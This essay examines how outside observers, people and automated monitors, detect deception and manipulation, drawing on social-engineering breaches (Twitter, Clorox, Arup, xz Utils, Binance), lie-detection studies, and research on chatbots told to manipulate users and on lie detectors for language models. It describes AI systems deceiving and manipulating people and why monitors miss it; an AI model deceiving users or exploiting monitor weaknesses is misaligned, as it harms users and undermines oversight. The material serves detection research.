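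### A few phone calls

The 2020 Twitter breach took about a day. *NYDFS Issues Report on Twitter Hack*, the law firm ArentFox Schiff's summary of an investigation by the New York State Department of Financial Services, reports that the hackers began calling employees on the afternoon of July 14, claiming to be from Twitter's IT help desk. SC Media's *Twitter hackers lured employees to give up VPN credentials* explains that the offer of help was believable because employees were working remotely and often had trouble connecting. The callers also appear to have researched people's jobs beforehand.

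Four Twitter employees gave away their login details, according to Orrick's *NYDFS urges regulating social media companies following hacks* (2020). The hackers then posted tweets promising to double any bitcoin people sent, and stole more than $118,000. Those tweets were probably the first sign to anyone outside the company that something was wrong.

The first warning inside Twitter came from employees the hackers targeted. CPO Magazine reports that some of them told the security team about suspicious calls on July 15. By 8:41 that evening, Twitter had cut off the hackers' access, at least 26 hours after the calls began. The employees' suspicions came too late to protect the people who sent bitcoin.

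In the Clorox case, the attacker reversed the roles, posing as an employee and calling the help desk. Clorox, which makes cleaning products, had hired the IT company Cognizant to run that help desk and is suing it over the attack. Computer Weekly's *Scattered Spider victim Clorox sues helpdesk provider* describes the complaint, which alleges that in a series of calls on August 11, 2023, the help desk reset one employee's password and other login protections without checking who was calling, then did the same for a member of Clorox's security team.

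Clorox says it detected the intrusion within three hours but still had to shut down several critical systems. It is claiming $380 million from Cognizant. Cognizant says that Clorox hired it for a narrow service, which it performed reasonably, and that Clorox's own security was inept.

Recordings of the calls exist, and Carrier Management (2025) describes three partial transcripts in the lawsuit. In these, the caller asks for a new password and the agent provides it. The caller was lying about who they were, but the request sounded just like the genuine ones that help desks receive all day, so a monitor looking for manipulative language would have found very little.

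The agent's side of the call was more revealing, because the agent didn't check the caller's identity. A listener or a fairly simple program could notice that without judging anyone's motives. TechInformed reports that, according to the complaint, the help desk didn't notify the employee or the employee's manager after the reset. A notification might have been the best way to detect the attack, since the real employee would have known at once that the request was false.

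### A staged meeting

Fraudsters used AI-generated faces and voices in the 2024 fraud against Arup, a British engineering company. According to Hong Kong police, an employee in the city received a message about a secret transaction that seemed to come from Arup's chief financial officer in Britain. The employee suspected phishing, but stopped doubting after joining a video call with fake versions of the finance chief and several colleagues. The employee then made 15 transfers, totaling about HK$200 million (US$25 million), to five bank accounts, and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office. Early press reports said the whole episode lasted about a week.

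The employee rightly suspected the message at first, but the meeting removed that suspicion. Seeing someone's face is a natural way to check a suspicious message, but the fraudsters had arranged this check themselves. A call to head office on a number the employee already had would have been much harder to fake.

The Arup fraud is weaker evidence of AI persuasion than it first appears. The police believed the fraudsters had prepared the footage in advance from existing videos. If so, AI supplied the faces and voices, but people planned the deception and no AI had to answer objections.

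### Months and years

The slowest of these attacks targeted xz Utils, a free compression tool included in many versions of Linux. Someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing to it in late 2021. In the spring of 2022, other accounts complained on the project's public mailing list that its maintainer, Lasse Collin, was too slow and should hand over to somebody else. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that xz was an unpaid hobby. Tan gradually gained the authority to publish new versions, and in February 2024 released one with a hidden backdoor that could have let the attackers into many servers.

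Five weeks later, a Microsoft engineer named Andres Freund noticed that logging in to a test machine took about half a second longer than it should have. He traced the delay to xz and exposed the backdoor.

The emails to Collin had been public for almost two years by then. Many people now think the complaining accounts were part of the operation, though nobody has proved it. But impatient users are common on volunteer projects, and a monitor that flagged every rude demand for faster updates would raise mostly false alarms. Any single email was less suspicious than the fact that accounts with almost no history were all pressing for a change that would benefit one newcomer. To notice that, a monitor would have had to look up the accounts as well as read their emails.

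The attackers who stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 also spent months preparing, but they needed only minutes to begin emptying its wallets. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes the company's incident report. In June, an engineer downloaded a developer tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance detected the infection and replaced his computer, but by then the attackers had learned what his job was and who he worked with.

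In September, someone posing as a project director at a nonexistent company contacted a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. The engineer had several interviews, including a video call with the supposed chief executive, and then downloaded a coding test that contained malware. On October 20, the attackers used his computer and one of Binance's AI tools to take over the systems of two other developers. Nine days later, they began the theft, taking 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP in the first four minutes.

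The theft came four to eight weeks after the fake recruiter's first message, depending on when in September the message arrived. Binance would have had difficulty noticing the conversation because the recruiter approached the engineer on an outside platform, and people looking for another job usually have good reason not to tell their employer. The recruitment platform, or a friend who looked up the company, would have had a better chance. Verizon describes fake recruitment as one way that spies build rapport with targets over a long period. About a quarter of the espionage incidents in its data involved social engineering.

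The first sign outsiders noticed was the movement of money. Binance put the start of the compromise at 20:05 UTC on October 29, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Probes Wider Breach After Estimated $6.3 Billion Theft* (2026). Two and a half hours later, *Binance Pauses Withdrawals Amid Potential Security Investigation* (Brooks, 2026) reported that billions of dollars in wallet movements had led to conflicting accounts of a possible hack. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, dated October 30, blamed a compromised laptop. The company published its account of the fake interview on November 3, five days after the theft.

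That alarm came after the theft had started, but it still helped Binance and its partners freeze or intercept about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total, by November 3. A monitor that detects only consequences may limit the damage when the act can still be reversed, as some money transfers can. It is less useful when the attacker wants a secret, because nobody can take back a secret once it has been disclosed.

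### What raised the alarm

| Case | First contact to damaging act | First sign an outsider could have seen | What raised the alarm | How late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, 2022 | Under 40 minutes (login blocked) | A lookalike web address | Employees who received the texts | About a minute after the texts |
| Twitter, 2020 | About a day | Tweets promising to double people's bitcoin | Employees who received the calls | The next day |
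| Clorox, 2023 (alleged) | Several calls on the same day | Password resets with no identity check | Signs of an intruder on the network | Within 3 hours by Clorox's count |
| Arup, 2024 | Within about a week | 15 transfers to five accounts | The employee's check with head office | After all the transfers |
| xz, 2021–24 | About 28 months | Public emails pressing the maintainer | A half-second delay in logging in | 5 weeks after the release |
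| Binance, 2026 | 4 to 8 weeks | Billions of dollars leaving its wallets | The wallet movements (first public alarm) | Up to 2.5 hours after the theft began |

In three of the six cases, the alarm came from a technical anomaly or an odd transaction. At Arup, it came from a check the employee made after paying. The messages or calls themselves raised the alarm only at Cloudflare and Twitter.

The attackers in those two cases approached several people, so each company had several chances that someone would be suspicious, and one report could protect everyone else. At Cloudflare, 3 of the 76 or more recipients entered their passwords, but one alert colleague was enough to start the response. The published accounts don't mention any such colleague for the Arup employee or the Binance engineer. A third party that can compare conversations, such as a phone company or a messaging platform, may therefore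 detect a mass attack that no single recipient would recognize, but it loses most of that advantage when the attacker spends weeks on one person.

How long an attack took had little to do with how early anyone noticed it. Cloudflare's employees reported a one-minute burst of texts almost immediately, while the pressure on Collin was publicly visible for nearly two years before anyone noticed the attack. More time makes detection more likely only if someone with a reason to be suspicious is looking.

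### Urgency, authority and a second channel

Urgency was not a reliable warning sign in these cases, though security training often tells people to look for it. The emails to Collin were impatient, and Verizon describes newer attacks that use urgency and distraction to get people past their usual caution. But the fake recruiter at Binance took the engineer through several rounds of interviews, and the caller in the Clorox transcripts reported an everyday problem. A monitor that relied on signs of haste would probably have missed both.

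More often, the attackers borrowed authority or an identity. They posed as an IT department, an employee, a finance chief and a prospective employer, and the Cloudflare texts imitated the company's own login system. The FBI lists posing as help-desk staff among the methods of Scattered Spider, the hacking group blamed for the Clorox attack. Such impersonation is also fairly common in large breaches. ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* reports that an IBM study of 602 breached organizations found social engineering, such as impersonating help-desk staff, in 13% of attacks, and voice and text-message phishing in 17%.

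It is hard for an outsider to tell from a transcript whether a speaker's authority is real, since real IT departments and finance chiefs give instructions too. The impostor lies about who they are, and checking that requires information from outside the conversation.

That is why it matters to have a second channel, meaning any way of checking a request that doesn't depend on the person making it. At Arup, contact with head office ended the fraud. At Cloudflare, the security key stopped the attack automatically, because it would not work with the fake site however convincing the text was. Clorox alleges that Cognizant skipped both the identity check and the notification that would have alerted the real employee. In the Binance case, looking up the company in an official register might have been enough.

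An attacker who keeps the target from verifying a request through a second channel sometimes leaves traces in the conversation, such as a request for secrecy, but doesn't always. The caller in the Clorox case didn't need to ask the agent to skip the check if the agent never started one. Confirming that a check took place may be easier than finding a manipulative sentence, and a company can require a check before every password reset or large payment.

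Some attacks leave even less evidence. Verizon describes breaches in which attackers cause a minor IT emergency, then pose as the help desk and offer to fix it. The victim shares access to their computer through approved software, and no malicious code runs. Both the technical record and the conversation can look like ordinary support until the attacker uses that access for something else.

### The attempts nobody writes about

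The pattern in these cases partly reflects which cases become public. If a target becomes suspicious and hangs up, there is usually no damage, no investigation and no report. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts. In 900, the target notices something odd and stops. In another 90, software blocks the attack. The last 10 succeed, and the victims publish what happened. All 10 reports will describe a target who didn't become suspicious in time, even though targets did in 90% of attempts.

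These numbers are invented, but real failed attempts clearly outnumber published ones. Binance says it stopped 57 suspected threats linked to North Korea in 2026, not counting the attack that succeeded. (The FBI blames North Korean hackers for the theft, which North Korea denies.) An account of how Binance noticed those 57 would be at least as informative as its report on the theft. If it showed that employees spotted most of them from strange messages, the lesson about words and consequences would be quite different.

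Verizon's data on simulated phishing suggest that far more people report a phishing email than fall for it. In its 2024 report, 20% of users reported the fake emails, while the median click rate in its 2026 report was 1.4%, though the two figures aren't measured in quite the same way. Of those who clicked, 11% also reported the email. A report from someone who has just been fooled can still start a response, provided that the company doesn't punish people for admitting it. Cloudflare made a point of not reprimanding the three employees who were fooled.

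Failed attempts become public when someone has a reason to describe them. Cloudflare published its account of a failed attack the day after Twilio, another technology company, announced that a very similar one had succeeded against it. Cloudflare also recommends several of its own products in the account. After the discovery of the xz backdoor, the OpenJS Foundation, which supports widely used JavaScript projects, disclosed that it had received a similar series of emails pressing it to give new people control of a project, and that it had not given them access. People at OpenJS had apparently found the emails suspicious, although similar messages had passed without comment on the xz mailing list in 2022.

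The published accounts also reflect the interests of whoever wrote them. A victim has reason to stress the attackers' skill. Cloudflare calls the attack it faced sophisticated and thinks it would have breached most organizations. Clorox wants compensation from its contractor, Cognizant, so it has reason to play down the attackers' skill. In its complaint, quoted in Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025), Clorox says Cognizant was "not duped by any elaborate ploy". Cognizant might have described the caller as more persuasive.

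Larger collections of incidents reduce this problem but don't remove it. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches from almost a hundred contributors, but it acknowledges that a culture of secrecy often hides the details and that some industries have to report more than others. Attacks that nobody noticed can't appear in any collection, and those may be the ones with the most convincing conversations.

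Because of this selection, these cases can't tell us whether conversations fail to raise an alarm in one attempt out of ten or one out of ten thousand. Selection has less effect on the order of events within a case. Arup and Binance show that weeks of contact, or a meeting with several apparent colleagues, can fail to alert anyone before the money moves.

The lack of AI persuaders also limits what the cases can show. Verizon finds that attackers already use generative AI to choose targets and gain access, and that the median attacker sought its help with 15 documented techniques. But several rounds of job interviews still take a lot of human labor, which limits how many people a gang can pursue at once. An AI that could conduct the interviews would remove much of that limit. It could also send each employee of a company a differently worded message with a different pretext, so colleagues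 who compared messages might not realize they came from the same attacker.

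## How well people detect deception from the outside

In laboratory experiments, researchers know which statements are lies, so they can measure how often listeners catch a liar, which they can't do with published attacks. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 reports of such experiments, in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths. They were right about 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

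In a typical experiment, 41 people each judged 16 clips of about 52 seconds, each showing a different stranger. Most clips had picture and sound, and usually half of them were lies. A speaker might lie about their opinion of a friend or deny having cheated in a game. The judges had to decide on the spot and couldn't look anything up.

Accuracy varied little from one group of participants to another. Half of the groups averaged between 50% and 58%, and none averaged more than 73%. Across 20 direct comparisons, police officers, judges, psychiatrists and others whose jobs expose them to lies did no better on average than other people.

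The judges tended to believe the statements, a tendency psychologists call truth bias. They correctly judged 61% of the truthful statements but only 47% of the lies. The 54% accuracy figure is the average of the two, so it applies only when half of the statements are lies. If nine in ten statements were true, the same judges would be right about 60% of the time (0.9 × 61% + 0.1 × 47%) without being any better at spotting lies. *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, Clare and colleagues, 2014) found in three experiments that accuracy rose with the share of true statements, both for people who took part in the conversation and for those who only observed it.

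### One deceptive conversation in a hundred

Most conversations that a bystander overhears are honest. Suppose bystanders judge 10,000 conversations, 1 in 100 of which is deceptive, as accurately as the people in the experiments did.

| | Judged deceptive | Judged honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 47 | 53 | 100 |
| Honest | 3,861 | 6,039 | 9,900 |
| Total | 3,908 | 6,092 | 10,000 |

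Only 47 of the 3,908 conversations that people judged deceptive would be deceptive, or 1.2%. Since 1% of all the conversations would be deceptive, people's suspicion adds almost no information. They would judge about 61% of all the conversations correctly. Someone who believed everybody would judge about 99% correctly but would detect none of the deception.

People suspect liars only slightly more often than they suspect honest speakers (47% against 39%), so their suspicion is very weak evidence of deception. It multiplies the odds of deception by about 1.2. If 1 conversation in 10 is deceptive, suspicion raises the chance that a particular conversation is deceptive from 10% to about 12%.

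Participants in the experiments had to judge every statement, but Bond and DePaulo suspect that people in ordinary life accept much of what they hear without considering whether it is true. A real bystander would probably accuse far fewer honest people of lying than the 39% in the table, but also miss more of the deceptive conversations. A long conversation also gives a bystander more evidence than a 52-second clip. People who had already seen or heard a speaker before judging them were right 56% of the time, compared with 52% for people who hadn't, so familiarity seems to help a little.

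### Why the signs are weak

People might do badly at detecting deception because they look for the wrong signs, in which case training should help, or because there are few signs to find. In a survey of 58 countries, the most common belief about liars in 51 of them was that they look away. Liars don't look away measurably more than honest people do.

But people don't necessarily use the signs they say they look for. *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) compared the signs that accompany lying with those that lead people to judge someone a liar, and found that the two largely match. For example, lies tend to contain fewer details than truths (a correlation of −0.20), and people tend to disbelieve statements with fewer details (−0.37). Eye contact was only weakly related to their judgments. Hartwig and Bond conclude that people rarely rely on the wrong signs, and that they fail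 mainly because the right signs are only weakly related to lying.

*Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research* (Levine, 2018) lists the results of a large 2003 review by Bella DePaulo and others. Of the 26 signs that researchers had studied at least 10 times, only 8 differed significantly between liars and honest speakers. The largest differences, in the number of details and in how uncertain the speaker sounded, were 0.30 standard deviations. If the number of details is normally distributed with the same spread for lies and truths, someone who judged by that number alone, using the best cutoff, would be right about 56% of the time.

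For several signs, the measured difference between liars and truth-tellers has also shrunk as evidence has accumulated. A 1981 review put the difference in vocal pitch at 2.26 SD, but the 2003 review put it at 0.21 SD and a later one at 0.18. Levine argues that some theories survive such results by explaining them away. For instance, if liars in an experiment show no sign of emotion, a theorist can reply that the stakes must have been too low, and cite the missing emotion as evidence of that.

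### Presuming honesty

Levine's own explanation is truth-default theory, which holds that people presume others are honest unless something makes them suspicious. In *Deception and Deception Detection*, a summary of his research, he argues that this presumption makes sense because most communication is honest. The presumption makes conversation efficient but leaves people open to an occasional lie.

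Levine thinks that accuracy is slightly above chance because a few people are very bad liars. The numbers make this plausible. People mistake about 39% of truthful statements for lies. If they suspected skilled liars equally often, and one liar in eight always gave themselves away, they would catch about 47% of lies, which is what Bond and DePaulo found. Most liars would then be undetectable, so the average would describe hardly anyone.

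Levine also finds that some people come across as honest, and that this has little to do with whether they are. More bystanders might therefore not help much, because they would tend to trust and distrust the same people. At Cloudflare, one alert colleague was enough, but employees there were examining a suspicious text message rather than a stranger's manner.

According to a rival account, interpersonal deception theory, people do sense deceit, and taking part in a conversation changes how well they judge it because liar and listener react to each other. The essay *Base Rates, Deception Detection, and Deception Theory*, a reply to one of the theory's creators, counters that people have repeatedly proved insensitive to lies whether or not they interact with the liar.

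In 11 studies from Bond and DePaulo's review, conversation partners and onlookers were about equally good at telling lies from truths. The partners were more inclined to believe the speaker, perhaps because disbelieving someone to their face amounts to calling them a liar. A relative who reads over someone's shoulder therefore starts out less trusting than the person in the conversation, but is no better at detecting lies.

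Having only the text doesn't seem to make deception much harder to detect either. People who read transcripts did about as well as people who heard the speaker or watched video with sound. They did better than people who watched silent video, who could tell almost nothing from the face alone.

### Context, evidence and questions

The standard experiment removes most of what people use to discover lies in ordinary life. Bond and DePaulo cite a study in which people described how they had discovered a lie. Participants rarely mentioned the liar's behavior at the time, and had usually learned the truth days, weeks or months later from physical evidence or other people. Levine adds confessions as another source. The postmortems fit this pattern, since a check with head office exposed the Arup fraud and the movement of money exposed the Binance theft.

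Levine reports that people judge more accurately when they know the context of a statement. A bank clerk who knows that the police never ask anyone to move savings to a "safe account" can recognize that lie from its content, however calmly the customer repeats it. This is compatible with truth-default theory, which says that people detect deception mainly through what someone says, the circumstances and persuasion, rather than signs of nervousness.

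According to Levine, questions that draw out useful information also improve accuracy, but merely hearing someone answer questions makes people more likely to believe the speaker without making them more accurate. A bystander therefore learns very little from the fact that a stranger "had an answer for everything." In the romance-scam trial, the volunteer who asked whether "he" was using AI, and accepted the explanation, may have become more trusting as a result.

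Another approach tries to make lying harder by adding to the speaker's mental workload, for example by asking for the story in reverse order. In theory, liars will struggle more than honest people because they are already working hard to keep their story straight. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, cite an earlier review in which accuracy was 71% with this kind of interview and 56% with a standard one. They also warn that researchers have often tested manual methods on small samples and on the same data they used to develop them, which inflates the results.

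Unlike a monitor that sees only a transcript, a bystander can ask questions, at least through the person in the conversation. Questions that exhaust a human liar probably won't work against a language model, which can rearrange a story in seconds. Questions whose answers someone can check elsewhere should work against both.

### Language models as lie detectors

Language models could read far more conversations than any person, but so far they have judged honesty about as badly as people do. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) gave four models 700 statements from five earlier studies, including hotel reviews, courtroom testimony and interviews with students who denied cheating. The models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash) were right 54.6% of the time and judged 58.3% of the statements true.

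The researchers told the models to apply one of seven theories of deception. In half of the tests, they also supplied relevant passages from the main works on that theory, which made no measurable difference to accuracy. The choice of theory had a slightly larger effect on accuracy, which ranged from 51% to 59%, and a much larger effect on bias.

| Theory in the instructions | Main idea | Share judged true |
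|---|---|---|
| Verifiability approach | Liars avoid details that someone could check | 32% |
| Truth-default theory | Most people are honest most of the time | 88% |

The theories mostly changed how suspicious the models were, without helping them tell lies from truths. The same could happen when a company rewrites its monitor's instructions. The monitor might flag three times as many conversations without getting any better at picking out the deceptive ones.

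The study doesn't show how well these models do without a theory, because every test named one. Markowitz and Levine describe earlier tests that didn't depend on a theory. In one, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Bard judged almost everything to be honest, even when the instructions were meant to prompt more skeptical judgments. In another, GPT-4o was nearly 80% accurate on courtroom testimony but only slightly better than chance on hotel reviews and opinions about friends. Stronger models now exist and might do better.

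Programs trained on examples of lies and truths detect deception better than people do. Loconte and colleagues combined results from 3,653 classifiers and estimated an average accuracy of 74.4% when half of the statements are lies. Newer technology has added little. Language models further trained on such examples were about 3.5 points more accurate than simple statistical programs, while large models only instructed to judge were about a point less accurate.

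That 74.4% probably overstates how well such a program would detect a new kind of deception. Accuracy fell by almost 5 points when researchers tested a classifier on a different collection of statements, and it can drop to chance when the subject changes, for example from false opinions to false intentions. About 42% of the reports used fake reviews. In the most popular collection, the genuine reviews came from Tripadvisor and the fake ones from paid online workers, so a program could score well by learning to tell the two groups of writers apart.

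The labels are also doubtful, since only 12% of the reports used statements that the researchers could fully verify. In trial transcripts, for instance, researchers often infer who lied from the court's decision, so a program that seems to detect lies there may partly be predicting verdicts.

Loconte and colleagues note that careful manual methods also reach 70% to 75% accuracy, and they suspect that accuracy has a ceiling. They attribute this more to the field's methods than to its software, and want researchers to build a large shared collection of lies in many languages. In the bystander example, a flag from a detector that is 74.4% accurate on both lies and truths would raise the chance of deception only from 1% to just under 3%.

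### When the persuader is an AI

A lie detector can't detect a message that misleads without lying. When the model had instructions to be truthful, much of its case for conspiracy theories misled in this way. A flattering message may also contain no false claims.

When an AI writes something false, many of the usual signs of lying will be missing. Theories of how liars behave generally assume that lying makes people anxious, guilty or mentally strained, and that this shows. Written text has no vocal pitch, and a language model can produce a detailed false account as quickly as a true one. If Levine is right that people mainly catch the few who lie badly, they may catch a fluent AI even less often than they catch human liars.

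The signs people rely on to detect deception may work in the AI's favor. Hartwig and Bond found that people associate deception with seeming incompetent or ambivalent and with giving few details. The AI that debated policy gave plenty of details, and people thought its arguments were strong, so it would look honest by these signs.

The people the AI talked to were poor judges of its accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of its claims that were false and people's sense that it had lied. People also felt they had learned about as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones, and both kinds were about equally associated with how far their views moved.

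This evidence is about people inside the conversation and about false claims, which aren't necessarily deliberate lies. A model that repeats an error it learned in training isn't deceiving anyone in the strict sense, and no detector of lies could be expected to catch it. An outsider may have an advantage in catching false claims, because a relative or a program reading the same messages has more time to look up the most important ones.

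A company that runs the AI can also look for evidence inside it. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four detectors at the UK's AI Security Institute. One used the model's written reasoning, one used the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, and two used its internal activations. When the researchers told 31 models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models.

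Cooney and colleagues then tested the detectors on models they had trained to state the opposite of the models' beliefs. The three detectors based on probabilities and activations did much worse. The one that read the models' reasoning was still right about 82% of the time, averaged over lies and truths. This was partly because the researchers' method of confirming a model's beliefs favored models that revealed them in their reasoning. The researchers conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes. An outside monitor usually can't see a model's probabilities, activations or reasoning.

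The lie-detection experiments don't measure how well people can judge whether one person is manipulating another. An onlooker could use the persuadee's replies as well as the persuader's words, and might notice someone making excuses or becoming frightened. But the onlooker would also have to decide where pressure becomes manipulation. The 54% figure is therefore only a loose guide to how well a relative or a bank clerk would spot manipulation.

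### Questioning a speaker or reading the transcript

Whether a speaker is an AI is a more clear-cut question than whether it is manipulating someone, and being able to question the speaker seems to matter more in answering it. In a Turing test, an interrogator chats with an unseen "witness" and decides whether it is a person or a machine. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (Rathi, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) used 500 transcripts from an earlier Turing test, half of them with human witnesses. Each of 109 students judged 50 of the transcripts, and two language models also judged them.

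| Judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People who had questioned the witness | 64.8% |
| Students who read the transcript | 48.6% |
| GPT-4, reading the transcript | 36.4% |
| GPT-3.5, reading the transcript | 31.4% |

The students judged the most convincing version of GPT-4 to be human 78% of the time, but real people only 58% of the time. Carelessness alone doesn't explain this, since they correctly identified ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, as a machine in 85% of cases. GPT-4 seems to have matched their idea of a person better than real people did.

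GPT-4 was wrong 64% of the time on an even mix of human and AI witnesses, which means it picked up a real difference between them but drew the wrong conclusion from it. When Rathi and colleagues showed it its previous transcripts and verdicts, without telling it which verdicts were right, its accuracy rose to 58%.

Unlike the readers, the interrogators could choose their questions, follow up on odd answers and notice how quickly the replies came. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of those advantages, because the interrogators came through social media, while the readers were psychology students earning course credit, who may have been less interested, especially by their fiftieth transcript.

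The students were less accurate on longer transcripts. Rathi and colleagues think this may be because interrogators ended a conversation early once they were sure of the answer, so the longer conversations were the harder cases. The models in this experiment are now old, and newer ones may be both more convincing as witnesses and better as judges, so the exact percentages are unlikely to hold.

A daughter who reads the messages on her father's phone is in the same position as the students. She could improve her chances by having him send a question she has chosen, but the interrogators, who could ask whatever they liked, were still wrong about a third of the time.

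## What automated detectors find in a transcript

Like the students who read Turing-test transcripts, an automated manipulation detector has the words of a conversation but can't question anyone. To build one, researchers start with a taxonomy, a list of defined tactics such as guilt-tripping or intimidation. They collect dialogues and ask annotators to mark which tactics each one contains. Then they either train a classifier on the labelled dialogues or instruct a large language model to apply the definitions. The detector gives each new dialogue a score or a yes-or-no verdict, which the researchers compare with the annotators' labels.

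Suppose a chatbot writes, "Your children will remember that you picked the cheaper car seat." Two annotators call this guilt-tripping, and a third calls it a fair reminder about safety. The majority label is "manipulative", so a detector that flags the message counts as correct, even if the third annotator was right. A detector's accuracy is therefore how often it agrees with a particular group of people, so it matters how well they agree with one another.

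### From film scripts to chatbots

*MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is an early collection of dialogues labelled for manipulation, with 4,000 taken from films. Seventeen college students did the labelling, three to a dialogue, using a list of 11 techniques and 5 vulnerabilities that a manipulator might exploit, such as low self-esteem. Their agreement on whether a dialogue was manipulative at all had a kappa of about 0.60, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The students therefore disagreed fairly often about the judgment a detector was supposed to learn.

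Wang and colleagues then tested several models on the dialogues where all three students had agreed. GPT-4 Turbo matched the students 66% of the time without examples and 72% with a few. A version of Llama 2 trained on the collection reached 77%. But about 69% of these dialogues were manipulative, so answering "manipulative" every time would have matched the students more often than GPT-4 Turbo did without examples.

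GPT-4 Turbo also wrongly flagged 312 of the 899 non-manipulative dialogues (35%), and the smallest Llama model flagged all but four. According to Dartmouth's *Can Large Language Models Identify Manipulative Language?*, the models tended to mistake foul language for manipulation.

The 35% probably overstates the false-alarm rate in everyday talk, because the researchers chose dialogues with suspicious features, such as the phrase "You are too sensitive." An earlier step gives a better idea of performance on unfiltered text. The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo search the whole film collection for manipulation, then checked 1,378 of the dialogues it flagged. Only 464 were manipulative, so about two-thirds of those flags were wrong. Today's models are much stronger and would probably do better.

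Film characters don't talk like ordinary people, so later collections used other sources. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) took conversations from reality television, and *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (2025) took 5,000 dialogues from web videos. These are closer to natural speech, though people on reality television know they have an audience. Neither collection includes conversations between a person and an AI.

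For *ChatbotManip*, Contro, Deol and colleagues (2025) had three language models write 553 conversations between a chatbot and an imaginary user. They instructed the chatbot to use one of seven manipulation tactics, to persuade by any method, or simply to help. Annotators found manipulation in 84% of the conversations with a prescribed tactic, 75% of those with only an instruction to persuade, and 10% of those with only an instruction to help.

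The 75% figure may partly reflect real manipulation, since a chatbot told to persuade may well resort to it. But some of it could come from the study's definitions. Annotators found gaslighting more often than any other tactic in these conversations, and the study defines it as making people doubt their own judgment so that they rely more on the manipulator's advice. Any good counterargument gives people some reason to doubt their judgment, so annotators could easily label honest disagreement as gaslighting. They agreed much less about gaslighting (0.38 on a scale similar to kappa) than about whether a conversation was manipulative at all (0.61).

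The best detector in the study, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an average F1 score of 0.62 across the labels. F1 combines the hit rate with precision, the share of flags that are correct, into one number between 0 and 1. On the simpler question of whether a conversation was manipulative, Gemini scored 0.91. But roughly 70% of the conversations counted as manipulative, so a program that flagged every one would have scored about 0.8. Contro and colleagues warn that a detector with this level of accuracy would probably raise too many false alarms in real use.

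Detectors do better when the definition is clearer. *Is this Chatbot Trying to Sell Something?* (Deol, Contro and Brandão, 2025) used a language model to write 630 conversations in which a chatbot recommended a product because the user asked, recommended one without being asked, or recommended nothing. Guessing would sort a third of them correctly. GPT-4 sorted 65% correctly when given only the definitions, and 86% when also given one example of each type. A program small enough to run on a user's own device reached 79%.

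Two people checking the labels found only 10 borderline cases, probably because who mentioned the product first is a matter of fact. But all the conversations of each type came from the same kind of instructions, so a detector could score well by recognizing the resulting style. A company that hides its sales pitch more carefully would be harder to catch.

Newer work hasn't settled what annotators should count as manipulation. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which studies AI agents trying to influence one another, 247 people answered yes-or-no questions about 300 transcripts. Two people judging the same transcript gave the same answers 68% of the time (a kappa of only 0.27). They agreed more often with the study's automated scorer than with each other, but they rejected about a third of its manipulation labels. The scorer applied that label even to an agent that reframed a finding.

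| Source | Conversations | Origin | Agreement between people | Best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 4,000 | Film scripts | 0.60 | 77% accuracy |
| Contro and colleagues | 553 | AI-written chats | 0.61 overall, 0.17 to 0.59 for single tactics | F1 of 0.62 |
| Deol and colleagues | 630 | AI-written chats | Two people checked labels together | 86% accuracy |
| *Inter-Agent Influence* | 300 | AI agents | 0.27 | No comparable figure |

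### Do the tactics show how far a person moved?

None of these collections records whether anyone's beliefs changed. Film characters and imaginary users have no beliefs to measure. *CogManip* (2026), a more recent test of manipulation over several turns, still uses a language model as the user to avoid harming real people.

The hidden-aim experiment by Shen and colleagues fills this gap because it recorded both the conversations and the beliefs of 1,035 real people. Each participant chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after 5 to 10 turns with GPT-4o. In four of the six groups, the chatbot had a hidden aim and could use one tactic per message, such as flattery, fear or scarcity. Two of those groups talked to a chatbot with a harmful aim, such as making the user dependent on it, and the other two to one with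 a beneficial aim. The remaining two groups talked to a neutral assistant.

Shen and colleagues then had GPT-4o score every conversation using the instructions from earlier detection frameworks and compared the scores with how far each person's belief had moved in either direction.

| What GPT-4o looked for | Correlation with size of belief change |
|---|---|
| Overall persuasiveness | 0.137 |
| Manipulation, using a framework for courtroom dialogue | 0.039 |
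| Fairness | 0.018 |
| Lying | 0.007 |
| Truthfulness | 0.004 |
| Manipulation, using the film-script framework | −0.022 |
| Any unethical persuasion strategy | −0.023 |
| Authenticity | −0.049 |

Only the correlation for overall persuasiveness was statistically significant, and it accounts for about 2% of the differences between people (0.137 squared). Overall persuasiveness was also the only score that didn't depend on finding something wrong with the chatbot's behavior.

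The researchers also asked four language models to predict each person's final rating from the transcript, the statement and the starting rating. The correlation between predicted and actual change ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. Adding the person's age, personality and other details made little difference.

### How fair is the comparison?

The language models that predicted belief change were given each person's starting rating, but the tactic detectors weren't, so these results aren't enough to show that a monitor should predict belief change instead of looking for tactics. Because extreme ratings tend to move back toward the middle, a program could do fairly well without the conversation by predicting that high ratings fall and low ones rise. Shen and colleagues don't report how well such a program would do, so it's impossible to tell how much of the 0.46 comes from the conversation itself.

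The average errors are another reason for doubt. People's ratings moved by an average of 15.7 points, up or down, so a program that always predicted no change would have an average error of 15.7 points.

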